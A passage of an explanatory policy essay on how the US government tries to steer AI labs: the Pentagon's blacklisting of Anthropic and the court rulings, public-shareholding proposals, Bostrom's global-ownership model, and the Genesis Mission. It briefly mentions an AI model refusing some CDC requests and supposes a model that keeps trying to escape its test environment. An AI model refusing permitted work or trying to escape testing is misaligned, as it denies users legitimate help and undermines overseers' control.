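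On 25 September the other court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his legal authority and that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's position on contract terms, not its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

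The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The timing gives the majority's view some support, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and the measures came only after it refused the clause. But Michael's memo cites the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown, and it's hard to see why press interviews would make sabotage more likely. Lin's reading seems better, at least for the public boycott, which had no basis in procurement law. The narrower exclusion is less clear-cut, because a department can reasonably hesitate to rely on a supplier it has fallen out with.

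Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, Anthropic stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects its business with civilian agencies and with contractors for their other work.

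Other officials meanwhile sought the company's help. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports indicated that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. At the end of July the Pentagon was still removing Anthropic's technology from its networks, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

### Who should decide what the military may do

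Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There was a serious democratic argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's terms of service. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden uses, private executives would decide much of what the armed forces could do, and they would also have to interpret those lists. Reasonable people disagree about when analyzing bulk data becomes mass surveillance, and a commander can't settle the question with a company's lawyers during an attack. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception.

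Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of something the military depends on. Katsas raised a related danger, that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can't switch off a model it has delivered, but the model can still refuse requests because of how it was trained. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Testing before use should catch most such refusals, though probably not all.

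The Pentagon also denied wanting either disputed use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. If that is true, the company's restrictions added uncertainty without preventing any abuse.

Anthropic could reply that restrictions on things the Pentagon never intends to do should hardly affect it. Its more important argument concerns the word "lawful", because the department's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits, often in secret, and a court may not consider the question for years, if ever. Legislators wrote the surveillance laws before a machine could read everyone's messages and combine them with other records, so a practice can be legal because nobody foresaw it. A supplier that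 refuses to take part brings the matter to public attention while legislators can still change the law, and its refusal also binds future officials who may be less scrupulous than the present ones.

The builder also knows things about the product that the buyer may not. If an aircraft maker warned that its autopilot could not land safely in fog, few people would accuse it of taking over the air force's authority. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning of this kind. Its objection to surveillance was mostly political, and the company had less special knowledge of that subject.

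The democratic argument is strong enough to justify ending the contract. It doesn't justify the boycott, because a supplier that offers to leave and help with the transition has no veto over anyone. But a company's refusal is also a weak check on misuse. Here, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, and Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own terms. The next company to refuse may not have good reasons, either. A supplier might use the same freedom to withhold help from an ally it disliked, and voters could not remove its chief executive.

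### Soft nationalisation

Two years earlier, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke had offered a framework for such disputes in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), a paper for the research group Convergence Analysis. They predicted that national security concerns would lead the US government to take control of AI labs gradually. They thought a single government project modelled on the Manhattan Project was unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. Instead, they expected officials to choose from policy tools such as contracts, regulation, security requirements and closer involvement in how a lab is run, and to use more of them as AI became more powerful.

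Cheng and Katzke's argument depends on separating ownership from control. A government controls a lab as far as it can decide what the lab builds, whom it employs and who may use its models, even if private investors keep every share. A government that can get what it needs this way has little reason to pay for the company or fight its owners in court. Cheng and Katzke therefore expected total nationalisation only as a last resort, after combinations of lesser measures had failed.

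The dispute supports much of this account. Hegseth started with a contract, then threatened to use one law and used two others, and nobody proposed to seize Anthropic. Even the Defense Production Act, the most coercive measure he mentioned, would have left the company with its owners. In June, a different department applied further pressure with an export order. The line between ordinary purchasing and state control also became as blurred as predicted, since Hegseth tried to use the Pentagon's position as a buyer to decide which other companies could deal with Anthropic.

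Events fit the prediction of gradual control less well. The government went from negotiation to a ban across all its agencies in three days. It also failed to get what it had asked for, because Anthropic kept both restrictions and a judge blocked most of the penalties. The designation reduced the Pentagon's influence over the company, since the Pentagon could no longer threaten to stop buying. The government was also divided, with one part of the Defense Department reportedly adopting Mythos while others removed Claude. A theory of soft nationalisation has to allow for officials who work against each other, and for a lab that would rather lose the contract than drop its restrictions.

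### What a large customer can learn and demand

As a customer, the Pentagon learned a good deal about Claude. Before each new model was installed, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers gave it prompts that resembled the intended work and compared its answers with human ones. Anthropic didn't supervise these tests, so the Pentagon could check the company's claims for itself, but it mainly tested whether the model suited its purposes. A buyer has no particular reason to ask what a lab is training next or how it uses unreleased models internally.

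Large customers can also raise standards. Anthropic had to pass lengthy vetting for its Top Secret clearance, and the government certified Claude for its strictest category of unclassified cloud work. Such requirements make it harder for spies to steal a model. The Pentagon could also use its contracts to require prompt accident reports or independent tests for loss of control. But it used its bargaining power with Anthropic to try to remove the two limits the company considered most important. It wanted a secure model that would do whatever the law allowed, so its view of a safety rule could depend on whom the rule restrained.

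It is unclear who oversees the government when it is the customer. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and much of that use was secret. Congress had required the secretary to explain milder alternatives so that it could check his decision, but Hegseth sent its committees six identical notices without that explanation. The emails and the risk memo became public because Anthropic refused the clause and could afford to sue. A lab that accepts "all lawful uses" gives up its contractual grounds for objecting, and if it later has doubts about a secret programme, it may not be free to tell anyone.

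## Proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies

The Pentagon lost most of its influence over Anthropic when it stopped being a customer. An owner is harder to remove, because a company can't cancel a shareholder's shares over a disagreement. In 2026 President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders all discussed giving the American public stakes in the leading AI labs, but of very different sizes. As far as is publicly known, the federal government had acquired no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early December.

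### The American proposals of 2026

The AI industry proposed public shareholdings before politicians did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested government stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to ArcaMax. Under his proposal, the companies would donate shares to start a public fund. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in AI developers and businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households.

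Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to hand over 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake in Anthropic. In his latest public comments, in an interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the labs, but when asked about taking shares he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

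Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the labs trained their models on everyone's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without paying, so the public should share both the wealth and the control. On 18 June he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would cover companies with yearly sales above $200 million from large AI models, AI data centres, the hardware inside them or advanced robots. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of every class. A company with a million shares would issue another million, and its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A business like Google's would first have to split off its AI work.

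Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimated in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Democrats made large gains in November's midterm elections, but the bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

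### What different kinds of share allow

A shareholder's influence depends on the rights that come with the shares. Non-voting shares bring dividends, if the company pays any, and a profit if the price rises, but no say in what the company does. Voting shares add the right to elect directors and approve a few large decisions, such as mergers. Shareholders don't normally vote on products or research, so a shareholder who thinks a model is dangerous has to persuade the directors to hold it back or vote to replace them.

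A board seat gives a government much better access to information. Directors may see training plans, accident reports and budgets that the company never publishes, and together they can dismiss the chief executive. But a director normally owes loyalty to the company and can't freely pass its secrets to a regulator. A single government director on a board of ten can also be outvoted on every decision.

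A golden share lets its holder veto particular decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government got one in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little oversight ordinary shares can bring. Trump said the government would help Intel, "but you have to give us 10% of the company" (CEOInterviews, *Donald Trump on government equity stakes*, 2026). Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. The government paid with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly grants for building American chip factories. It agreed to vote its shares as Intel's board recommends on most matters, and it took no board seat or right to inside information.

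The government's Intel stake has been profitable on paper. Trump put the gain at about $50 billion in June 2026 and $60 billion in September. But the stake is a nearly useless model for overseeing an AI lab, because it would give officials only the information other investors have and no power to stop anything. Trump's influence over Intel had other sources. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned none of the company, he publicly demanded that its chief executive resign, and the two men then met at the White House.

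Nobody has published terms for the 5% that OpenAI reportedly offered. If they resembled Intel's, the public would get money and no oversight.

Sanders's bill would give the government far more control over the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. The president would appoint the commission's members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The directors it elected could put public safety ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties to the company. The commission would also have to publish its votes every three months, which would make it easier to hold to account than the officials who sent Anthropic a private letter in June.

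With half the votes, however, the commission could only block things that needed a majority, such as the budget for a new data centre. It couldn't force a change without winning over at least one other director or some of the private owners. Managers usually decide when to train or release a model, so a tied board would leave them free to continue work already under way. Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down", but 50% of the votes might not be enough for that.

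Another clause, which could matter more for superintelligence, forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. As the owner of half of every leading lab, the commission could in principle tell them all to slow down together, so that none lost ground by being careful. The clause is a normal precaution against price-fixing, but a court might well apply it to a joint slowdown too. The bill would also not cover a start-up that was building superintelligence and selling nothing, because it would never reach $200 million in sales.

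### What a safety order would cost the owner

OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A 5% stake at that valuation would be worth $62.5 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, based on figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so a 5% stake would have been worth about $87.5 billion.

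Suppose the government owns 5% of OpenAI, and government testers find that the company's newest model keeps trying to break out of its test environment. The regulator orders OpenAI to hold the model back for six months. Investors expect lower sales and perhaps more such orders, so the company's value falls by a fifth, or $250 billion. (Anthropic's shares moved by nearly as much on their first day of trading, when they rose 17%.) The government's stake loses $12.5 billion because of its own regulator's order.

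| Government's stake in OpenAI | Value at $1.25 trillion | Loss if the company's value falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $62.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 10% (as in Intel) | $125 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% (Sanders's bill) | $625 billion | $125 billion |

The president who appoints the regulator's head would see a loss on the government's shares, and so would a Treasury that had counted on the money, even if the regulator's own budget were unaffected. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), even a small stake would give the government a financial reason to help these companies grow, which fits Trump's dislike of regulation.

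The sums exaggerate the change in one respect, because the government already has an interest in the labs' profits through tax. Federal corporation tax takes 21 cents of each dollar of profit. A 5% stake would entitle the government to about 4 cents more, bringing its total interest to about 25 cents. The 50% stake in Sanders's bill would bring it to about 60 cents. Judged by money alone, a 5% stake would create a modest new conflict of interest, while a 50% stake would create a very large one.

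Shares affect politicians differently from future tax receipts, though. Labs that lose money pay little tax, but their shares can already be very valuable, and a president can announce the gain, as Trump does with Intel. Paying the returns to households would extend the conflict of interest to voters. If a safety order reduced the value of Sanders's fund by a fifth for a year, a payment of $1,000 per person would fall by about $200, and opponents could accurately say that the order was costing a family of four $800.

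A stake in only one lab would also raise the suspicion that the government was favoring that lab over its rivals. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic in June 2026, the order that took Anthropic's models offline would have helped the government's own investment, even if officials had acted in good faith. Equal stakes in all the leading labs would remove that suspicion, which is an argument for Altman's version. The government would still have a reason to protect those labs from newcomers and from free open-weight models.

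Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want protection. A fund could shield them from regulation and Chinese competition, and might also commit the government to rescuing them. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". Sanders's bill would forbid using the fund to save a failing AI company, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere, and would face more pressure to do so if every household had an interest in the shares.

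Unlike an ordinary investor, a government has to deal with the damage when a lab's model harms people outside the company, so it would still have reasons to issue the order. Kalash's proposal to keep the shares in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate AI would also help. But the conflict remains while the same president or party controls both the fund and the regulator.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

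Nick Bostrom also wants governments and citizens to buy shares in AI companies, but he would open ownership to the whole world. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more publicly traded companies would develop AGI. In his detailed example, private investors, pension funds and foreign governments could all buy shares. Even rivals of the United States could take part, up to perhaps 20% for any one country.

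The company could issue several classes of share with equal rights to profits but different numbers of votes. Bostrom gives the example of 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that had accepted rules for responsible AI. That would give countries a reason to accept the rules.

Foreigners will not invest much if they expect the American government to take the company once it succeeds. Bostrom therefore wants the government to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes on it or force foreign owners to sell. The company could also put some data centres abroad, where the United States couldn't easily seize them. Bostrom considers giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would stop working unless enough of those countries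 kept sending a signal.

The company's board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources for checking on managers. Charities with a duty to benefit humanity would ideally hold a good part of the shares. The host government would still regulate the company. It could forbid a product, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

Bostrom thinks this would be fairer and more practical than a national effort like the Manhattan Project, especially if AGI may arrive soon. Company law, stock markets and property rights already exist, and courts know how to enforce them. A new public project would need enormous funding and a new organisation, and an international one might need years of treaty negotiations. The labs' leaders and investors would also have less reason to resist a plan that let them keep their companies. He expects rival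 states to race or sabotage a little less if they own part of the leading company. A company and a government that both had real power could also restrain each other, whereas a secret national project would give all the power to the security services.

Events since Bostrom wrote the paper in 2025 support part of his argument. Anthropic's flotation and a private sale of shares together raised about $119.5 billion, so private investors can evidently provide money on the scale of a large government programme. Trump's statement that he would not nationalise the labs is the sort of informal pledge Bostrom asks for, but it is weak because a president can change his mind. Sanders's bill proposes the kind of tax that would frighten the investors Bostrom hopes to attract.

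Foreign data centres and treaty rights that stop Washington from seizing a company might also help the company resist a genuine safety order. Investors have used treaty rights to challenge safety policy before. When Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early, the Swedish utility Vattenfall brought a claim under an energy treaty, and in 2021 the German government agreed to pay it about €1.4 billion. A treaty for AI companies would need a clear exception for safety, and lawyers would dispute what it covered.

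### Whether many owners restrain a board

Bostrom supports his claim about fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of 0.96. Global shareholding would therefore be somewhat less unequal, but both figures are very high, and most people in poor countries would own nothing under either plan.

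The comparison works better for profits than for control. If, using Bostrom's illustrative share classes, 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but he also suggests that founders might receive the most powerful class, which could leave a handful of people in control of a company with millions of owners around the world.

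Equal votes would help less than one might expect, because managers end up in control when ownership is spread among many small shareholders, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means explained in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Someone with $500 in an AI company has no good reason to spend a week studying its safety tests, because one small vote won't change the result. Most people leave voting to fund managers. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares them to elected politicians who act for their voters, but savers choose a fund for its fees and returns and seldom know how it votes.

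A better reason to think wide ownership would encourage caution is that diversified investors also own the companies a lab could harm. A founder whose whole fortune is in one lab may accept a gamble that could make it the most valuable company in history. A pension fund with small stakes in companies across the economy would lose heavily if the lab's model damaged banks or power grids, so it should want the lab to take fewer risks. Some large investors reason this way about climate change. But the fund would also gain if AI made its other companies more profitable, and it would need to know about a dangerous experiment before it could object.

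Listing a company on the stock market provides outsiders with slightly more information about it. Anthropic now has to publish regular accounts and warn investors about serious risks. Bostrom gives these disclosures as one reason labs have stayed private, since competitors can read them too. The disclosures cover finances and lawsuits, but very little about what a model did in recent tests.

Spreading ownership of an AI company widely mostly shares out its profits. Restraining the company would have to fall to people with the power and information to do so. Anthropic tried one way of arranging this in 2023, when it gave a trust the power to elect a growing number of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, so the arrangement separates control from profit, unlike ordinary shares. Bostrom also proposes oversight beyond shareholder control. He thinks ordinary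 rules will be too slow if AI advances very fast, and he suggests placing officials inside the company or giving it a permanent oversight board. Both measures would work equally well if the government owned no shares.

### The case against any state ownership

Adam Thierer rejects both Sanders's half share and Trump's partnerships. In an essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that a government which owns part of an industry has to decide which companies deserve help and which uses of their products are acceptable, so companies compete to please officials instead of customers. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with that of the existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that set American air routes and fares, decided that the airlines had captured it, and helped to abolish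 it.

Thierer worries most about speech. People increasingly get information through AI models, and a government that owned shares in AI companies could press them to change what their models tell users. He points out that the Trump administration has already used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He thinks officials could use the same kind of influence to change a chatbot's answers about the president.

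Kahn warned about regulators who protect the companies they regulate, but the airline board he chaired owned no airlines, so his warning counts against a licensing system for AI at least as much as against public shares. The record of public bodies that both promoted and regulated nuclear power is more direct evidence. Thierer's steel example is stronger, because officials kept a factory open by using a power they had obtained in a national security deal. But the example also shows that a golden share works, and a veto over the release of dangerous models would be more useful to a safety regulator than 5% of the profits.

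Supporters of public shareholdings reply that governments can own shares without running companies. Norway's oil fund holds more than $2 trillion, and Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil money for decades. Sanders adds that American public pension funds already own hundreds of billions of dollars in company shares. If the new fund had no voting rights, it would also have much less power over speech.

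One weakness of the comparison with Norway is that an American AI fund would make public payments depend on a few labs that the same government has to regulate. Zuckerman describes how Norway's fund spreads oil money over thousands of companies around the world to make the country less dependent on one industry. Norway can therefore impose a costly rule on almost any of those companies without noticeably affecting the fund's total.

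Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every business. Taxes can share the gains without giving officials seats on company boards. The revenue comes later, though, because a lab that spends all its revenue on computing has no profit to tax, even though its early investors may already be rich. A government could partly address this delay by taxing investors when they sell their shares. It would still need a separate law to stop a dangerous model, as it would with almost any of the proposed shareholdings.

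## The Genesis Mission: public money, national laboratories and publicly built models

A government that pays for research can choose the work, while one that buys shares in AI companies hopes to profit from work they have already chosen to do. The main American programme that pays for research in this way is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025 to speed up science with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

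Trump put the Department of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission. The department runs 17 national laboratories and sponsors more basic research in the physical sciences than any other federal body, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

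### What the mission had delivered by late 2026

The mission's central product is a computing platform that connects the department's supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Trump's order gave officials 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show it working on at least one scientific problem. They presented it in Washington on 22 July in a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Researchers can log in through their home institutions, choose a company's model and use it without waiting for a purchasing department.

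On the same day, the department announced its first 278 research awards. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply and safely. Most of the others are nine-month awards to small teams, with results not due until 2027. By late 2026 the mission had a platform and its first projects, but it was too early to tell whether it had made science more productive.

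Officials now describe this work as "Super Intelligence". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the term to a simulation of a fusion device and a larger database of RNA structures, among other projects. These are useful tools for specialists, but none of the twelve large projects in the announcement aims at superintelligence in the usual sense.

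### Who trains the models

The Department of Energy adapts private companies' frontier models rather than training its own. Its AI agents run on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry", according to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a department fact sheet from April 2026. Staff at the national laboratories tune these models for energy and nuclear weapons work. They also train specialised models from scratch on simulations and experiments, for example to predict how a material will behave.

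Funding for the specialised models is modest. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million for the consortium that builds them, out of $320 million the Department of Energy awarded for AI in science in December 2025.

Genesis-Science-1 comes closest to a general-purpose public model, but a private company, Arcee AI, is building it. According to Arcee's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company finds the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model. Government scientists supply experimental data and old simulation records, set realistic tasks and judge the answers. Anyone will be able to download the finished weights. Arcee does not appear to have released the model by early December.

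The 24 original partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic also contributed, although FedScoop had found it missing from the partner list in March, when the department was reviewing its use of the company's technology after Trump's ban.

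### The budget beside one company's spending

In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). By comparison, Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, most of it on servers and data centres.

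| Genesis money | Amount | Time Alphabet took to spend as much in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research awards under the March 2026 funding call | $294 million | 28 hours |
| 2027 budget request for an AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 5 days |
| Company tools and credits pledged in October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 10 days |
| Federal commitments announced in July 2026 | $5 billion | 20 days |

The comparison is rough because Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and serve its cloud customers. But much of the Genesis money pays for scientists and experiments, so the gap in spending on AI itself is probably wider.

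Congress has not accepted all of the administration's plan. For 2027, Trump requested the $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office and proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion. His request would have cut funding for biological and environmental research by more than half. The House's spending bill left the new office unfunded and gave the Office of Science $8.53 billion, more than it had in 2026, though the House Appropriations Committee included support for Genesis in that sum. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

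Gil wants Congress to provide more money for research and to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Without such a law, a later president could end the mission by cancelling the order.

### Apertus: a model that a state did build

Two public universities in Switzerland, the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne, trained a general-purpose language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters. The team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer.

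A standard rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The final training run would use just below the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours to complete it. At a commercial rent of $2 to $3 an hour, the run would cost roughly $9 million to $13 million. Salaries, earlier experiments and the supercomputer itself would add a good deal to that.

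On release, Apertus performed about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from July 2024 that was not the best available even then. Two months before Apertus came out, xAI released Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 80 times as many as Apertus.

The Swiss team published Apertus's weights, intermediate versions and training code, along with the means to reconstruct its training data. Outside scientists can therefore investigate how the model acquired a particular behaviour, which the leading labs do not allow with their best models. For the price of a few miles of motorway, a rich country can get a model whose making it fully understands and people who have trained one, but it can't get close to the frontier.

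The United States could come much closer to the scale of leading private training runs if it chose to. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned machine at Argonne with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Solstice could repeat the final Apertus run in under a day and a run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. The department would still need engineers who can manage such a run, and scientists could not use the machine for other work until the run ended. But a lack of chips alone does not explain why the government relies on private models.

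### Safety rules as a condition of money: the case of recombinant DNA

Public funding can also serve as regulation. The best-known example began in the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory carrying a gene for a toxin or a cancer virus. In 1974 they called for a pause on the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 they discussed safeguards at a conference at Asilomar, California. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for this "recombinant DNA" research based on the discussion.

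The guidelines had four main parts:

- They prohibited six kinds of experiment, including copying the genes for powerful toxins and deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment.
- They set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, while P4 required a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses.
- For riskier work they also required biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
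- They made scientists assess the hazard before starting, and made their institutions set up committees to check the facilities.

Scientists who took NIH money had to follow these rules or risk losing it. Other federal agencies applied the rules to their own grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients in Israel and Italy without the necessary approval, and he lost federal grants as a result.

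The guidelines did not cover privately funded work because scientists accepted them as a condition of NIH grants, and the NIH had no general power to regulate research. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, had started with private money two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws could not cover all such research and recommended a new one. Congress considered several bills over the next two years but passed none.

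In practice, the gap was smaller. Many companies said they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them compulsory for everyone working there. The NIH's 1978 revision also tightened the condition by requiring any institution that received NIH support for recombinant DNA research to apply the guidelines to all its work of that kind, whoever paid for it. A university could no longer move a forbidden experiment to one of its privately funded laboratories.

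The same revision relaxed many of the containment requirements because of growing evidence that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared. A funder can make such changes faster than a legislature, which is an advantage with a technology that develops as quickly as AI. But the NIH was also promoting the research it restricted, so the public had to trust that it was relaxing the rules for scientific reasons.

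### What Genesis requires of the people it funds

Trump's order requires cybersecurity, compliance with secrecy and export rules, and strict vetting of the platform's users. These measures protect government data and computers from outsiders. The order does not prohibit any kind of AI experiment or require a test for dangerous abilities before someone trains or releases a model.

Genesis grants carry one requirement derived from the 1976 rules. The Energy Department's general regulations for research grants require anyone working with recombinant DNA to follow the NIH guidelines. A university team that uses AI to design an enzyme must therefore meet biosafety rules when it makes the DNA, but the order sets no equivalent rule for the AI model. LawAI, a legal think tank, saw the mission as a timely opportunity to modernise oversight of research with both helpful and harmful uses.

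The department has taken some precautions in individual projects. Its models team is developing tests of safety as well as scientific accuracy. Under the plan for Genesis-Science-1, approved software tools run in closed environments, and people must approve decisions about safety, security and publication. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* also rules out giving the model blanket access to the department's systems. But these controls are part of the software around the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The project's description implies this by leaving each institution to design and enforce its own controls.

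The March funding call, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), exempts the national laboratories from all its administrative provisions because their contracts with the department govern their work. The provisions also may not apply to companies and universities that receive money through special agreements for consortium members. To be sure of covering all these recipients, a safety rule would have to go into those contracts and agreements as well as the call.

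Even then, it would have little leverage over the leading AI companies. The department expected industrial partners to receive at most about a fifth of each team's budget. A fifth of the whole $294 million would be $59 million, spread over many companies. OpenAI alone has pledged to give the government $200 million, so the threat of losing a grant would put little pressure on it.

The government could get more leverage from access to its data. It holds scientific records that companies want and could not easily recreate, including decades of results from its own experimental facilities. It could offer them only to companies that let outsiders test their most capable models. Following the NIH's 1978 rule, it could apply that condition to models trained with private money too. A company might still refuse, since it can build a very capable model without fusion data.

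### Public experts and a public stake

The strongest argument that Genesis helps oversight is that it gives government scientists daily experience with advanced models. Some of these scientists also know things that no AI lab does. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, developed a classifier to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. A private company could not have designed it as well alone, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. That work began before Genesis, but the mission should produce more people who can do it.

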